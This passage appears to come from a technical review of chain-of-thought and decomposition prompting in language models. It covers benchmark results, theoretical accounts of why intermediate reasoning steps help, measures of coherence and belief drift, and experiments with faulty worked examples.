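SCAN suits least-to-most prompting because each phrase in it has the same translation wherever it occurs. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) uses CFQ, a benchmark of English questions that a system must convert into database queries. In CFQ, the right translation of "a art director" depends on the rest of the sentence, so a model given only those words cannot translate them correctly every time.

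Dynamic least-to-most prompting has the model parse the sentence grammatically and uses complete, simpler sentences as subproblems. A program then picks between 4 and 35 worked examples that match the parse. In the formula, the contents of the later prompts now depend on D. The method scored 95.0%, compared with 90.9% for the best earlier system, which needed training on the full dataset. On a sample of 500 questions, it scored 94.4%, while chain-of-thought prompting scored 87.2% even with a vote over 16 outputs.

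Two other methods do not fix the plan in advance. In *Successive Prompting for Decomposing Complex Questions* (Dua, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), the model asks one simple question and answers it before choosing the next. *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) also chooses subproblems as it goes, and it sends each one to a handler, which can be a specialized prompt, a further decomposition or an ordinary program such as a search engine.

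| Method | Where subproblem qᵢ comes from | What the prompt for its answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Least-to-most | A complete list, drawn from p(D given Q) | Fixed examples, all earlier subproblems and answers, qᵢ |
| Successive prompting | p(qᵢ given Q and earlier subproblems and answers) | Examples similar to qᵢ, the source passage, qᵢ |
| Decomposed prompting | p(qᵢ and handler given Q and earlier subproblems and answers) | The handler's own examples, qᵢ |

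Dua and colleagues call the steps latent. They tested a 6-billion-parameter model on DROP using F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. Chain-of-thought prompting scored 27.6 and successive prompting scored 29.9, or 31.9 when a calculator handled the arithmetic.

Khot and colleagues tested the value of separate prompts more directly. Their task was to pick out, say, the third letter of each word in a list and join the results. As a control, they wrote out the whole procedure from their decomposed prompts as one long chain of thought, so that both conditions had the same intermediate steps. The separate prompts still did better. Their accuracy stayed close to 100% as the lists grew, while the accuracy of the chains fell. For this task, at least, a product of specialized conditionals was a better model than a single continuous text.

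Separate prompts are also easier to fix. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) had people inspect the intermediate results of such programs, find the failing step and rewrite only that step. Accuracy at describing the placebo in a clinical trial rose from 25% to 65%, and accuracy on questions about language-processing papers rose from 38% to 69%.

### Explicit plans and newer models

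*Test-time Scaling of LLMs*, a 2025 survey, describes chain-of-thought prompting as implicit decomposition and warns that plans written by a model can be unstable or suboptimal. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by supplying plans that people had checked. They gave nine models 1,433 questions that combine several facts, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. In one condition, they followed the least-to-most pattern by sending each subquestion as a separate request with earlier answers filled in.

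Models of up to about 70 billion parameters often became much more accurate. On the Bamboogle set, Llama 3.3 70B went from 45.5% to 68.3%. GPT-5.1 rose only from 84.6% to 87.0% there and fell from 53.9% to 46.1% on the harder MuSiQue set. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash also lost accuracy on most of the six sets. Bad plans cannot explain these losses. Madhwal and colleagues suspect that such models already carry out the necessary steps themselves, and GPT-5.1 did run with its reasoning switched on, even for the "direct" answers. Accuracy may also have fallen because each request contained one subquestion without the original question.

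When a model's direct answer differed from its step-by-step answer, the direct answer was more likely to be wrong, especially in the strongest models. Madhwal and colleagues therefore have the model reply that it doesn't know when the two answers differ.

Small gains can also occur because the baseline answers already contain reasoning. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) asked 29 open-weight models for a final answer without any working. On GSM8K, 43% of the replies were long anyway, and most of those contained reasoning. On competition mathematics, Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off gained only 2.7 points from chain-of-thought prompting when the baseline was its replies to this request. It gained 16.0 points when the baseline was answers that the researchers had started for the model and cut off after a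 few words. The study did not test decomposition, but any method that researchers compare with "direct" answers has the same problem.

Extra structure in a prompt can hurt models that have learned to reason. In *CODE-DITING* (2025), small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs judged code best with the plainest prompt. Decomposition may still shorten such models' reasoning. On one tool-use task in *D-CORE* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 wrote 1,616 tokens of reasoning. When the task was split into three subtasks, it wrote 799 and reached the correct result. This is a single case, and prompting for decomposition didn't always work, so the researchers built it into training.

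The clearest remaining use is on extremely long tasks. If errors are independent, a model that gets 99.9999% of its steps right would complete a million steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports solving a 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million steps, without a mistake. The system samples several candidates for each step and chooses between them by vote. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided steps shrank exponentially until none were left.

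## Why can intermediate steps help when they add no new information?

A model looks nothing up while writing a chain of thought. It generates each token from the question, its fixed weights and, when sampling, random draws. Yet PaLM answered about three times as many GSM8K questions correctly with chains as without them, so the model could already supply something that its direct answers left out.

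A perfectly coherent reasoner would gain nothing from intermediate steps, because its direct probability for an answer already equals the sum over chains. In the pens example, a coherent model would answer 15 with probability 0.60 whether it replied directly or wrote a chain first. Any single chain moves that probability to 0 or 1, but the average over chains is still 0.60. With greedy decoding, steps could even hurt such a model, since its most probable direct answer would be 15 while its most probable chain ends in 12. If steps make sampled answers more accurate, the model's direct estimate must be worse than the one obtained by summing over its own chains.

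The two estimates come from different prompts, so such a gap is not a contradiction within the language model. Even if one prompt let the model write steps or skip them, an immediate answer would correspond to the empty chain, which is a single term of the sum and can have any value. The two numbers conflict only when we read them as estimates of the same fact, such as how many pens are in the box.

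### A learner that sees only neighbouring variables

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, attribute the weakness of direct answers to the training data, in which most documents deal with a few closely related things. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but the page on France rarely mentions Paris's climate. A model trained on these pages could learn both facts well and still do badly when asked directly about the climate of France's capital.

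The same situation with numbers needs three variables, A, B and C, each equal to 0 or 1, where A influences C only through B. Suppose that P(B=1 | A=1) = 0.9, P(C=1 | B=1) = 0.8 and P(C=1 | B=0) = 0.1. The true probability of C=1 given A=1 is then

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

A learner has seen A together with B, and B together with C, but never A together with C. Asked directly, it has nothing to go on and answers 0.5. Its estimates of the links are imperfect too. Say that each puts a weight of 0.8 on the truth and 0.2 on one half, which turns the three probabilities into 0.82, 0.74 and 0.18. Chaining them gives

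0.82 × 0.74 + 0.18 × 0.18 ≈ 0.64

The error falls from 0.23 to 0.09, although the learner received no data between the two answers. Its information about A and C was stored in the two links, which the direct answer did not use.

Prystawski and colleagues prove a general version for a row of variables Y₁, …, Y_N in which each depends only on the one before. Each variable has k possible values, and a training example shows two neighbouring variables and nothing else. The learner is an ideal one, the distribution q that minimizes

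R(q) = H(p, q) + H(u, q)

Here u is the uniform distribution, and H(p, q) is the cross entropy, which is the average of −log q over the training distribution p. The first term is small when q predicts the training data well. The second term pulls q toward equal probabilities.

For neighbouring variables, the best q is a weighted average of the true conditional probability and 1/k. For variables that never appear together, the first term drops out and the best q is simply 1/k, like the answer of 0.5 above. If the learner instead works through all the variables in between, its estimate is on average

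λ × p + (1 − λ) × 1/k

where p now stands for the true probability and λ is the product of the weights that the links put on the truth. The direct estimate misses p by |1/k − p|, and the chained estimate misses it by only (1 − λ) times as much. Chaining therefore always reduces the bias, unless the true probability happens to be 1/k and both estimates are right. The advantage fades with distance, though. With a weight of 0.8 per link, λ is 0.64 for two links and about 0.11 for ten.

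The proof needs one more condition, given in the paper's appendix. For any value of the later variable, its probabilities given each value of the earlier one must add up to 1. Chaining helps in the example above even though 0.8 + 0.1 is only 0.9, but it doesn't always help when the condition fails. If the three probabilities were 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9, the correct answer would be exactly 0.5, so the uninformed direct answer would be perfect, while chaining would give about 0.52. The proof doesn't need this condition if the learner falls back on each variable's overall frequency instead of 1/k. Prystawski and colleagues observed that trained networks tend to do this.

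### The experiment with Bayes nets

The theorem describes an ideal learner, so Prystawski and colleagues used Bayes nets to test whether a transformer, the type of network behind language models, behaves the same way. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every setting of the variables pointing to it. They generated 100 nets, each with 100 variables that could be 0 or 1 and 100 randomly placed arrows, and kept the 10 with the strongest dependencies between certain pairs of variables that were not neighbours. In each net they held out 25 of these pairs, which means that the two variables in a pair never appeared in the same training sample.

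The researchers trained small transformers of about 33 million parameters from scratch, using a million samples per net. Each sample was a list of lines such as "X42=1". In the local condition, each sample covered a randomly chosen variable and others near it in the net, with a fifth of them left out at random. In one comparison condition, the neighbourhoods came from a different net, so variables that appeared together were usually only weakly related. In the other, each sample included nearly all the variables.

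After training, the researchers asked for the probability of one variable in a held-out pair given the other, in three ways:

- In direct prediction, the model gives the probability at once.
- In scaffolded generation, the researchers list the variables that lie between the two, and the model fills in their values before it gives the probability. This resembles least-to-most prompting with a plan written by someone else.
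- In free generation, the model chooses the intermediate variables as well as their values, as in a chain of thought.

The last two methods averaged over 10 sampled sets of intermediate values, which approximates the sum over chains.

| Training data | Mean squared error of direct prediction on pairs seen together | Free-generation chains that covered every path of influence | Did steps help on held-out pairs? |
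|---|---|---|---|
| Local neighbourhoods | 0.003–0.004 | 70% | Yes |
| Nearly all variables | 0.013 | 69% | Hardly |
| Neighbourhoods from another net | 0.052–0.056 | 34% | No |

With local data, scaffolded and free generation were about equally accurate on the held-out pairs, and both were significantly more accurate than direct prediction. In free generation, the models produced useful intermediate variables without being told which ones to use. On pairs that had appeared together, direct prediction was already almost perfect, so intermediate steps could add little. When the neighbourhoods came from another net, the models did not learn relationships that they could usefully chain together.

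As a further control, the researchers had the models fill in the same number of irrelevant variables before answering. This did no better than direct prediction, so for these small networks the benefit came from the content of the steps. The result doesn't settle the question for large models, whose direct answers may also be worse because they can do only limited computation before the first token.

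With one or two sampled chains, the probability estimates had a higher squared error than direct prediction, because a single set of intermediate values can be far from typical. With more than three chains, the error was lower than for direct prediction. The number of chains matters less to a user who wants only an answer, because answers drawn after a single chain have, over many repetitions, the same distribution as the average over chains.

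Local data also made learning faster. With local data and free generation, the error levelled off after about 200 million training tokens. Models trained on all the variables, including the pairs otherwise held out, needed about 650 million tokens to predict those pairs directly with the same accuracy.

Unlike the theorem's learner, the networks trained on properly local data didn't simply give an uninformed guess for pairs they had never seen. Their direct predictions for these held-out pairs had a mean squared difference of about 0.115 from each variable's overall frequency, compared with 0.029 or less when the neighbourhoods came from another net. These predictions were still worse than what the networks could work out in steps.

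### Facts learned apart in large models

Nobody can list which facts appeared together in a language model's training data. To get around this, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught existing models invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city named Showing. They then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born. Because the people are fictional, a model cannot remember the combined answer from its original training.

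The researchers made 693 such pairs of facts and phrased each fact in 30 ways. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also contained the combined question, answered both with and without the intermediate step, so that the models could learn how to connect facts. On the other 243, all four models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-4o, did well when they wrote the spouse's name first. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. Llama could answer some questions directly if the two facts appeared together in a training document or in the prompt.

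*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) offers a reason why intermediate steps can help, based on a simplified model. Training that strengthens the weights leading from A to B and from B to C doesn't necessarily strengthen those leading from A to C. The network learns to produce B when given A, and C when given B, so writing B down gives it the cue for C.

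One of Balesni's experiments fits the locality explanation less well. The researchers taught Llama only the first fact, for instance that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, and relied on what the model had already learned about Scala. No document connected the person with Scala's creator or release year, yet the model answered about 20% of questions linking them correctly without writing any steps. It recalled the new facts almost perfectly and the old ones about 65% of the time, so most of the possible gain from writing steps remained. The model can evidently sometimes combine separately learned facts without writing steps, but Balesni and colleagues have no explanation for why it makes such a difference that one of the facts is already familiar.

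Models have also improved at directly answering chained questions about real facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* uses questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Without writing anything first, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-link questions and 34% of the three-link ones. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. Progress hasn't been steady, as Opus 4 did better than the later Opus 4.5. But the locality of training data is a property of the text, and these models differ in how well they overcome it.

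### When single steps are easier to estimate

A direct estimate can be worse than a step-by-step one even when the relevant variables appear together. Uncertainty accumulates over steps, so the most probable final result may stand out less clearly than the most probable next step. Wang, Dong and Lei (2026), in *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, analyze this for learners that only count. The prompt contains example runs, each moving through T steps among a small number of states. The direct learner sees where each run starts and ends, and predicts the most frequent end. The step-by-step learner sees the whole run, finds the most frequent move at each step and follows these moves to the end.

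The number of examples a learner needs grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the margin between the probabilities of the most probable outcome and the next one. One of the paper's cases has two states. The first step leads to state 1 with probability 0.8, a margin of 0.6, and the second step leaves the state unchanged with probability 0.7, a margin of 0.4. Over both steps together, state 1 has probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, so the margin falls to 0.24. By this measure, learning to predict the final state directly takes (0.4 / 0.24)², or about 2.8, times as many examples as learning the second step, which is the harder of the two.

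Direct learning can also need fewer examples than learning from steps. In a second case, the smallest margin is 0.2 for any single step and 0.28 from start to end, and the direct learner needs only about half as many examples. Steps help most clearly when they all follow the same rule. An example with T steps then contains T observations of that rule, and the number of examples needed falls roughly in proportion to 1/T. If every step follows a different rule, the observations cannot be pooled, and the theory guarantees no such reduction.

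This is at best a partial answer to the puzzle. In Wang's model, the examples with steps do contain extra information, because they show intermediate states that the direct learner never sees. Wang and colleagues also assume that following the most probable move at every step leads to the most probable final answer, which is not true in the pens example.

### How coherent are current models?

If direct estimates are often worse than assembled ones, the two should disagree when we ask a model for both. The probability test by Potash measures this disagreement. One of its items asks whether a textile plant will close, given reports from several newspapers. The latent variable is whether one of them, the Gazette, is careful or careless. From the records in the prompt, the Gazette is careful with probability 0.258. The plant will close with probability 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it is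 careless, so the overall probability is

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307

The model gives each of these numbers separately. Potash then subtracts the log-odds of the assembled probability from the log-odds of the direct one, where the log-odds of p are ln(p / (1 − p)). When the probabilities are near one half, a difference of 0.1 in log-odds corresponds to about 2.5 percentage points.

A difference can arise because the model's answers vary with the wording of the question, or because its judgments are inconsistent. To tell these apart, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. Differences that scatter around zero across wordings are noise, which averaging over several askings would remove. Any differences that persist after averaging suggest that the judgments are inconsistent.

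| Model | Mean difference (log-odds) | Persistent part | Rewording noise | Assembled estimate closer to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 40% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 49% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 39% |
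| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 44% |

The persistent part is a root mean square, which gives large differences extra weight, so it can exceed the plain mean in the first column. Its confidence interval includes zero for Opus, Grok and GLM. GLM and Gemini have the same mean difference, but GLM's comes mostly from unstable answers, while Gemini's judgments stay inconsistent no matter how the question is asked.

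The last column goes against a simple reading of Prystawski's result, because for every model the direct estimate was closer to the truth more often than the assembled one. When the two differed by more than 0.5, Gemini's assembled estimate was closer in 64% of cases, but Haiku's was closer in only 28%. DeepSeek's assembled estimates failed mainly because its estimates of the latent variable's probability were wrong.

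The test conditions explain much of this. The prompt contains all the evidence, whereas the three-variable learner is missing some variables, and the assembled estimate combines separate judgments, each with its own error. The test also compares probabilities that were all stated after reasoning, not an immediate answer with a sum over sampled chains. Coherence can therefore be high here even if reasoning produces a large gain.

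A gap between the direct answer and the assembled estimate is still a useful warning sign. In every model, direct answers that differed from the assembled estimate by more than 0.5 had at least twice the error of those that differed by 0.1 or less. The two nearly matched when the prompt gave every number and the task was simple calculation. The gap was largest for verbal evidence about several linked claims, averaging 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Longer reasoning did not make the models more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus wrote 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, and DeepSeek wrote about 16,900.

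### Do forecasts drift along a chain?

We can also check coherence one step at a time. A coherent reasoner's probability for an answer may change with each step, but its average over the possible next steps equals its current value. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. If a reasoner expects its probability for an answer to rise on average, that probability should already be higher. In the pens example, two of the three chains open with "4 × 3 = 12". That opening has probability 0.75 and lowers the probability of 15 from 0.60 to 0.35 / 0.75, or about 0.47. The remaining chain has probability 0.25 and raises the probability of 15 to 1. The average is still 0.75 × 0.47 + 0.25 × 1 ≈ 0.60.

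He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for predictable changes in six models of 2024 and 2025. The questions concerned future events, contested opinions from an online forum, and whether a conference would accept a paper. A second model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and rated how strongly it supported a given claim, from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted a straight line,

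change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × earlier belief

and used the slope β₁ as their score. For a martingale, the slope is zero. A slope of 0.1 means that a belief which starts at 0.8 moves, on average, 0.06 higher per step than one which starts at 0.2.

The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject that used chain-of-thought reasoning. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. The models tended to reason toward whatever they favoured at the start. Oddly, all three exceptions occurred on paper decisions under a prompt that told the model to stick to its initial view. Random errors in the ratings cannot explain the positive slopes. If a rating of the earlier belief is too high by chance, the change that follows will look too small, which pushes the slope down.

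A predictable change can improve an estimate. When the three-variable learner works through B, its estimate moves from 0.5 to about 0.64 on average, which breaks the martingale property but brings it closer to the true 0.73. Steps could not improve the estimate without some predictable change of this kind. The drift that He and colleagues found is different because it follows the initial opinion, whether or not that opinion is right. In forecasting, setups with a steeper slope had larger errors, and at a slope of about 0.04 the forecasts were worse than always answering 50%. The study did not establish the same connection for paper decisions. Of the six models, only DeepSeek R1 had been trained to reason by reinforcement learning, and its slope was positive in all nine of its combinations.

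The martingale property also fails when a model writes answers without reasoning between them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in its context. Its average probabilities shifted during roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting a few independently sampled answers in the prompt removed most of the early shift. Stable averages are necessary for a martingale but don't prove that the process is one.

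These studies concern beliefs that a model expresses. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, instead use actual success rates and define two quantities at each point of a chain. The "verdict" is the probability that the chain will end in a correct answer if the model continues. The "commitment" is the probability that the model's answer is correct if it has to stop now. The verdict averages over everything the model might write next, so it is a martingale by definition. The commitment can drift, and its expected remaining drift equals the verdict minus the commitment. At the start of a chain, the commitment is the accuracy of a forced direct answer and the verdict is the accuracy after reasoning, so the gain from intermediate steps is the total expected drift.

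The researchers measured the commitment in six small reasoning models on competition mathematics by copying the chain every 512 tokens and making the copy answer immediately. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, the answers of chains that were still running improved by a total of 8.5 percentage points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 20.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. The change was positive in all 11 configurations, although the confidence interval included zero in one.

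Continuing rarely turned a right answer into a wrong one. The researchers generated four new continuations from each of 379 positions where the smaller model already had the right answer. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, and all four continuations kept the right answer at 348 of the positions.

At 90 of these points they also inserted a sentence in which the model appeared to correct itself and adopt a wrong answer. The model was then right only 32.2% of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when it could continue reasoning, almost the same as the 94.4% without the insertion. It could still work out the correct answer, but when forced to answer immediately, it mostly repeated the false correction.

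## What do the worked examples in the prompt contribute?

The probability of a chain depends on the whole prompt, and in the 2022 methods most of the prompt consisted of worked examples. The notation p(T | Q) leaves these examples out. To account for them, theorists add a second latent variable, the task θ, which the examples illustrate without naming. In the letter-joining prompts, θ is "join the last letters of these words", and the model has to infer this from the solved lists.

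Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues proposed this reading in *An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). They assumed that a hidden variable governs all the words in each training document. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer that variable from the words so far, and it has to make the same inference from a prompt full of examples. The task corresponds to the kind of coin in the earlier example, and each worked example is another toss of that coin. Xie and colleagues showed that if a language model has learned the true distribution of text perfectly, it recovers the right rule as the number of examples approaches infinity.

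### A task, several steps and an average

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods*, extended the idea to chains. Each example is a sequence z₀, z₁, …, z_H, in which z₀ is the question, z_H is the answer and the items between them form the chain. Every item depends on the task and on the earlier items of the same example:

p(z₀, …, z_H | θ) = p(z₀ | θ) × Πₕ p(zₕ | z₀, …, zₕ₋₁, θ)

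All n examples and the new question come from a single task θ, and the examples are independent given that task. Each pretraining document likewise contains several examples of one task, including their reasoning chains. The task for each document is drawn from a prior π(θ).

One of the paper's tasks is to double a country's telephone code. The prompt contains two examples, such as "The US has area code 1, so the answer is 2", followed by a question about Japan. GPT-3.5 gave Japan's code as 81 and the answer as 162. It failed when the examples contained only the answers, 2 for the US and 66 for France.

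For a perfectly trained model, the probability of an answer is a Bayesian average over tasks:

p(A | prompt) = Σ_θ p(θ | prompt) × p(A | Q, θ)

The second factor is the answer marginal for a single task, so the full expression sums over chains within each task and then over tasks. The model can compute this average without a list of tasks, because predicting the next step correctly when the task is unknown is equivalent to averaging over tasks. The result holds if the number of training documents is unlimited, the network can represent the true distribution, and the prompt has a nonzero probability under that distribution.

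Hu and colleagues also show how a transformer could compute such a Bayesian average. In a special case where each step is a linear function of features of the earlier steps, plus random noise, an attention layer can weight the steps in the examples by their similarity to the current partial chain. As the number of examples grows, the layer's output approaches the Bayesian average up to a scale factor. This proves that suitable parameters exist but leaves open whether training finds them.

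### Two tasks in numbers

Suppose that only two tasks could explain the country prompt: doubling the telephone code, with prior probability 0.1, and giving the country's place in some ranking, with 0.9. Let each plain example be three times as probable under the first task as under the second. An example with a chain mentions the telephone code, so let it be nine times as probable. The odds in favour of doubling then start at 1 to 9 and grow by a factor of 3 or 9 with every example:

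| Number of examples | Probability of the doubling task, plain examples | Probability of the doubling task, examples with chains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.988 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.999 |

If the model gives the correct answer, 162, with probability 0.9 under the doubling task and never under the ranking task, its probability of answering correctly is 0.45 after two plain examples and 0.81 after two examples with chains. More examples cannot raise this above 0.9, because the model gets the doubling task wrong 10% of the time even when the examples leave no doubt about which task is meant.

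### How fast the error shrinks

Hu and colleagues measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/q), where p is the distribution of answers for someone who knows the task and q is the model's distribution. Their main bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples:

error ≤ C × H × b × M / (δ × √π(θ*)) × e^(−λn) + pretraining error

Here C is a constant, θ* is the correct task, and M is the number of rival tasks. Tasks that lead to the same answers by different routes, as Newtonian and Lagrangian mechanics do, don't count as rivals. The bound b limits how far the trained model's log-probabilities can be from the true ones. The rate λ measures how easily complete examples, including their chains, distinguish the tasks. Formally, it is a lower bound on the squared Hellinger distance, 1 − Σ√(pq), between the correct task and any rival. This distance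 is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. At λ = 0.5, ten more examples shrink the first term by a factor of about 150 but don't reduce the pretraining error.

The simplest version of the bound assumes a finite number of tasks, a correct task that occurs in pretraining, and a new question of the same type as the examples. It also assumes that the examples come from the correct task, so it doesn't cover faulty examples.

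To test the rate, the researchers trained small GPT-2-style transformers from scratch on data that meet these assumptions. The hidden task was a random two-layer neural network, and each example gave an input, an intermediate result and an output. The logarithm of the error fell in a nearly straight line over the first 20 examples, as it should under exponential decay, and then levelled off. Including the hidden layer's output as the intermediate result reduced the error considerably, while including the second layer's weights barely helped. In a similar test with decision trees, the model with chains learned from fewer examples, but the model without chains had caught up after 100 examples.

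### Better on average, not on every task

Hu and colleagues also prove that, averaged over tasks and prompts, examples with chains are at least as good as plain ones for any number of examples. An example with a chain contains everything in the plain example plus the reasoning steps, and extra data cannot make an ideal Bayesian's estimates worse on average. It can still make them worse in a particular case, just as five heads in a row can make a fair coin look biased.

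They illustrate the exception with invented equations between cities, in which each name stands for a longitude rounded to a whole number. "Paris + Beijing" is 118, because the longitudes are 2 and 116. GPT-4 saw ten examples and solved 200 new equations:

| What the examples contained besides the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.5% |
| An explanation of the rule and both longitudes | 81.5% |
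| One longitude | 70.5% |
| Population facts about one city | 2.5% |
| Population facts and one longitude | 66% |
| Population facts and both longitudes | 80% |

According to the paper, accuracy collapsed to 2.5% because the steps were uninformative, but the theory doesn't quite predict this. A step that is equally probable under every task doesn't change the posterior over tasks, so accuracy should have stayed near 59.5%. Either the population facts were misleading, perhaps because they suggested a task about inhabitants, or GPT-4 doesn't average over tasks as the theory assumes.

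### Familiar steps in a new order

Hu assumes that the pretraining data already contain chains for the task. Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, object that this assumption may obscure how step-by-step reasoning emerges from ordinary text. In their model, each pretraining document follows one elementary task, while a chain strings several together. A word problem about boxes of chocolates, for instance, may require multiplying, then subtracting, then stating the result. The language model has learned each elementary task, but its pretraining data may never have combined them in this order, so the examples in the prompt have to reveal the whole sequence of tasks θ₁, …, θ_L.

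Adding more examples is also not guaranteed to help. Jiao and colleagues define the ambiguity of a prompt as 1 minus the probability of its most likely task. "Albert Einstein was" is ambiguous because "German" and "a physicist" both fit. If we ignore the influence of earlier examples on later ones, the part of their error bound that comes from ambiguity is proportional to (cε)ⁿ for n plain examples. Here c is the largest ratio between the prior probabilities of two tasks, and ε is roughly the odds against the intended task in the most ambiguous example. When the examples are vague or the intended task is rare, cε can be 1 or more, and then this part of the bound does not shrink as examples are added.

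For examples with chains, the corresponding factor is (cε)^(nK), with c and ε now defined for single steps. K is the number of steps at which any two candidate sequences are sure to differ, and each of these steps counts as further evidence. If cε = 0.5, four plain examples give a factor of about 0.06, and four examples with chains and K = 3 give about 0.0002.

The numerical guarantee is much weaker than these factors suggest. The theorem bounds the difference between two probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so the bound is useful only when it is below 1. One of its terms grows with the vocabulary size raised to the power of the document length. With 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary and documents of only ten tokens, that term falls below 1 only after more than 10²²⁵ tokens of training data, ignoring constants. Another term is the mismatch between the task sequences in pretraining and those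 in the prompt, divided by a probability of the prompt. The paper's definitions imply that this term is at least 1 if the prompt can only come from sequences that pretraining never contained. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing in the case that Jiao and colleagues wanted to explain. They give a better description of what the model has to infer, but no useful limit on its error.

### Examples with faulty reasoning

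If worked examples teach a model how to reason, wrong reasoning in them should make its answers worse. In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) altered one element of the examples at a time and tested a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM. In one condition they replaced numbers, dates or sporting activities with placeholders such as Greek letters. In another they made the patterns wrong, with equations like 5 + 3 = 7.

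| Accuracy (%) | Word problems (GSM8K) | Dates | Sorting | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 10.1 | 31.6 | 46.0 | 71.1 |
| Normal chains | 27.4 | 45.2 | 60.6 | 93.7 |
| Placeholders | 25.7 | 37.4 | 61.8 | 92.1 |
| Wrong patterns | 24.4 | 44.8 | 64.8 | 46.0 |

Wrong patterns in the worked examples reduced performance little or not at all on three of the four tasks. But removing the words and leaving only the equations eliminated the gain on word problems.

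The sports task asks whether a sentence such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" is plausible. A normal chain names the player's sport, then the sport the action belongs to, and compares the two. When the examples named the wrong sport, accuracy fell below that of direct answers and slightly below chance, so the content of the examples clearly influenced the model on this task.

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, made more drastic changes. They rewrote all eight arithmetic examples by hand so that the steps no longer led to the answer. In one question, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The faulty chain computes 42 − 32 = 10, then 10 + 35 = 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach the correct answer of 39. In a separate condition, the chains used numbers and a story unrelated to the question.

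| GSM8K accuracy (%) | Direct answers | Valid chains | Invalid chains | Irrelevant chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 15.4 | 48.5 | 39.5 | 11.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.2 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 16.2 |
| Flan-PaLM | 21.8 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 64.5 |

Wang and colleagues report that invalid examples preserve 80 to 90% of the performance achieved with valid ones. With invalid examples, text-davinci-002 kept about 73% of the gain that valid examples gave over direct answers. The model didn't copy the faulty reasoning. When its final answer was right, its steps were almost always sound, and when the answer was wrong, it made the same kinds of errors as it did after valid examples. It did tend to go off topic when the chains in the examples were irrelevant to their questions. In 15 of the 20 outputs that Wang and colleagues inspected, it wrote about something other than the question, often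 cats and dogs or passengers and buses.

These results contradict the version of the theory in which θ is a procedure that the model infers from the examples. The examples are very improbable under "solve the problem correctly" and more probable under "write bad arithmetic, then state the right answer", so a model that inferred θ literally should write bad arithmetic itself. Hu's theorem doesn't apply to examples from outside the correct task, so the results don't contradict it.

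Wang and colleagues reply that the examples mainly specify an output format, in which the model writes steps, keeps them in order and stays with the question. The model learned in pretraining how to carry out such steps. In Bayesian terms, invalid examples can still point to ordinary problem-solving because the alternative task, writing bad arithmetic followed by correct answers, is so rare in training text. Suppose the prior odds of this alternative against ordinary problem-solving are one in a million, and each faulty example multiplies them by 3. After eight examples the odds are 3⁸ / 1,000,000, or about 0.007, so ordinary problem-solving is still far more probable. If each example multiplied the odds by 10, they would be 100 to 1 in favour of the alternative. The reply therefore holds only if faulty steps are weak evidence for the alternative, and it implies that enough of them should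 eventually make the alternative more probable. Neither of the 2022 studies tested this by varying the number of faulty examples.

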